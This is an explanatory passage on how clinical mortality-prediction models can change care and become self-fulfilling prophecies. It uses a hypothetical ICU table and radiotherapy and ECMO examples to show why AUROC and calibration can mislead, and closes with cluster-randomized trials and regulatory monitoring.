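As the asthma example showed, a mortality model's predictions depend on the care that past patients received. Once doctors use the model, it also influences care. Balcarcel and colleagues contrast this with a weather forecast, which has no effect on the rain.

A prediction can improve care. For example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure never falls. The warning then counts as a false alarm in the hospital's statistics, even though it led to successful treatment.

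Showing predictions to doctors can also cause deaths. A hypothetical example shows how the helpful and harmful cases would each look to a hospital that monitors its model. The model gives 900 of 1,000 ICU patients a 5% risk of death and the other 100 a 60% risk. While the predictions are hidden from doctors and every patient receives full treatment, 45 of the first group and 60 of the second die, as predicted. The hospital then shows doctors the predictions. In the helpful case, early treatment saves 20 of the high-risk patients. In the harmful case, doctors withdraw life support from 75 of them, chosen without regard to who would have recovered. All 75 die, as do 15 of the remaining 25.

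| Situation | Deaths among the 100 at high risk | All deaths | Observed/expected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | 60 | 105 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Early treatment | 40 | 85 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Withdrawal of life support | 90 | 135 | 1.29 | 0.83 |
| Withdrawal, after retraining to predict 90% | 90 | 135 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The AUROC falls in the second row, where using the model saves lives, and rises in the third, where using it leads to 30 more deaths. A hospital that used AUROC to decide whether to keep the model would therefore make the wrong decision in both cases.

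van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove when this happens in a simplified setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and they now treat only patients on one side of a risk threshold. If everyone used to get a treatment that helps all of them, and doctors now reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC can't fall, even though the patients who lose the treatment do worse. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, it sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Good results on past data, including data from other hospitals, offer no protection.

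Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To spare people the side effects, a hospital treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, but they are the ones it would have helped most because fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation. Without it they die even sooner, and the model then separates the two groups better than before.

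Calibration is more likely to reveal the problem. In the table, the withdrawals raise the observed-to-expected ratio to 1.29, which is a warning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no group's outcomes. If 60% of patients with a predicted risk of 60% died before the model was introduced, and 60% still do, the model has not changed average mortality among such patients, provided the mix of patients is the same.

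A harmful model can still look well calibrated in two ways. The first is by predicting too many deaths from the start. If the model had predicted 90% mortality for the high-risk patients, its ratio of observed to predicted deaths in the silent run would have been 105/135, or 0.78. The extra deaths from the withdrawals would then have raised the ratio to 1.00, and a hospital that had skipped the silent run would see only that second ratio.

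The other way is retraining, as in the last row. Under the limits that Pardo and colleagues suggest, a ratio of 1.29 is high enough to trigger retraining, which would remove the warning while the deaths continued.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe how such a cycle could work with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient and others like them don't get it and die. When developers retrain the model on the new data, the predicted chance of survival drops to 0%. ECMO might improve in the meantime, but the hospital would never find out, because it no longer tries it on these patients.

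A prediction can also cause harm that can't be detected by counting deaths. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died three days later anyway, the prediction was right. But the doctors can't know that, because the case looks the same as one in which the patient would have recovered with continued treatment, so they can't learn from it whether their threshold for withdrawing support is too low. The Level of Care Study suggested that doctors' own forecasts create the same problem, but a model used in many hospitals could repeat one error in all of them.

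### Models and trials that account for treatment

One response is to predict the risk under each possible treatment. Such a model might estimate that a patient has a 70% risk of death without ECMO and 50% with it. An ordinary model gives a single estimate, based on a mix of patients who got the treatment and patients who didn't. Separate estimates are more useful for deciding whether to treat, because a patient at very high risk may still benefit greatly. However, Balcarcel and colleagues note that a high risk may mean ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant.

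A model can't easily learn how ECMO changes a patient's risk of death, because doctors choose who gets it. If they choose fitter patients, the treatment will look better than it is. Researchers can correct for recorded differences between patients, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impressions. Randomized trials avoid this problem, but few are large or detailed enough to train such a model.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) discusses a simpler remedy, giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the cycle in the ECMO example, but it leaves fewer patients to learn from, and they may be unusual. Patients whom doctors kept treating despite a poor prediction probably had some advantage the others lacked, so a model trained mainly on them could be too optimistic about the rest.

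Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both regard the cluster-randomized trial as the best test of whether using a model helps patients. The trial compares deaths between units with and without the model, so it doesn't matter whether the predictions came true. It has to count all deaths, and ideally record survivors' condition, because a model that changes decisions about life support could shorten ICU stays and save money while more patients die.

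Balcarcel and colleagues also note that a trial can take years, during which patients and treatments change, and that its result may not apply to other hospitals or to an updated version of the model. They recommend recording how often staff act on the predictions. A model that seems to overestimate risk is probably wrong if staff ignored its predictions, but if they usually acted on them, they may have prevented some of the predicted deaths.

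### What regulators monitor

Regulators have paid more attention to whether a model stays accurate than to how it affects patients. The US Food and Drug Administration has published guiding principles on machine learning in medical devices (2021) and on predetermined change control plans (2023), which let a developer describe future updates in the first application for approval instead of seeking a new approval for each one. Both documents call for monitoring after release, but van Amsterdam and colleagues find that they focus mostly on predictive performance. They make the same criticism of a 2023 paper from the European Medicines Agency, which covers AI in the development and use of medicines rather than hospital software in general.

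A change control plan suits a model that needs regular recalibration, as most ICU models do. But if the plan requires the developer to retrain the model whenever predictions and deaths diverge, it could automate the cycle in the ECMO example. Monitoring would have to include how often doctors withdrew or withheld treatment at each level of predicted risk, and whether that changed after the model was introduced.

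Letting clinicians review a model's logic, as the FDA calls for, doesn't solve this problem. In the ECMO example, an explanation could correctly list the stem-cell transplant as the main reason for the low predicted survival, and the doctor would have no way to tell that earlier refusals of treatment had helped lower the prediction. The TRIPOD+AI checklist has a similar gap because, according to Balcarcel and colleagues, it does not require authors to report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow from them, might affect its performance once it is in use.
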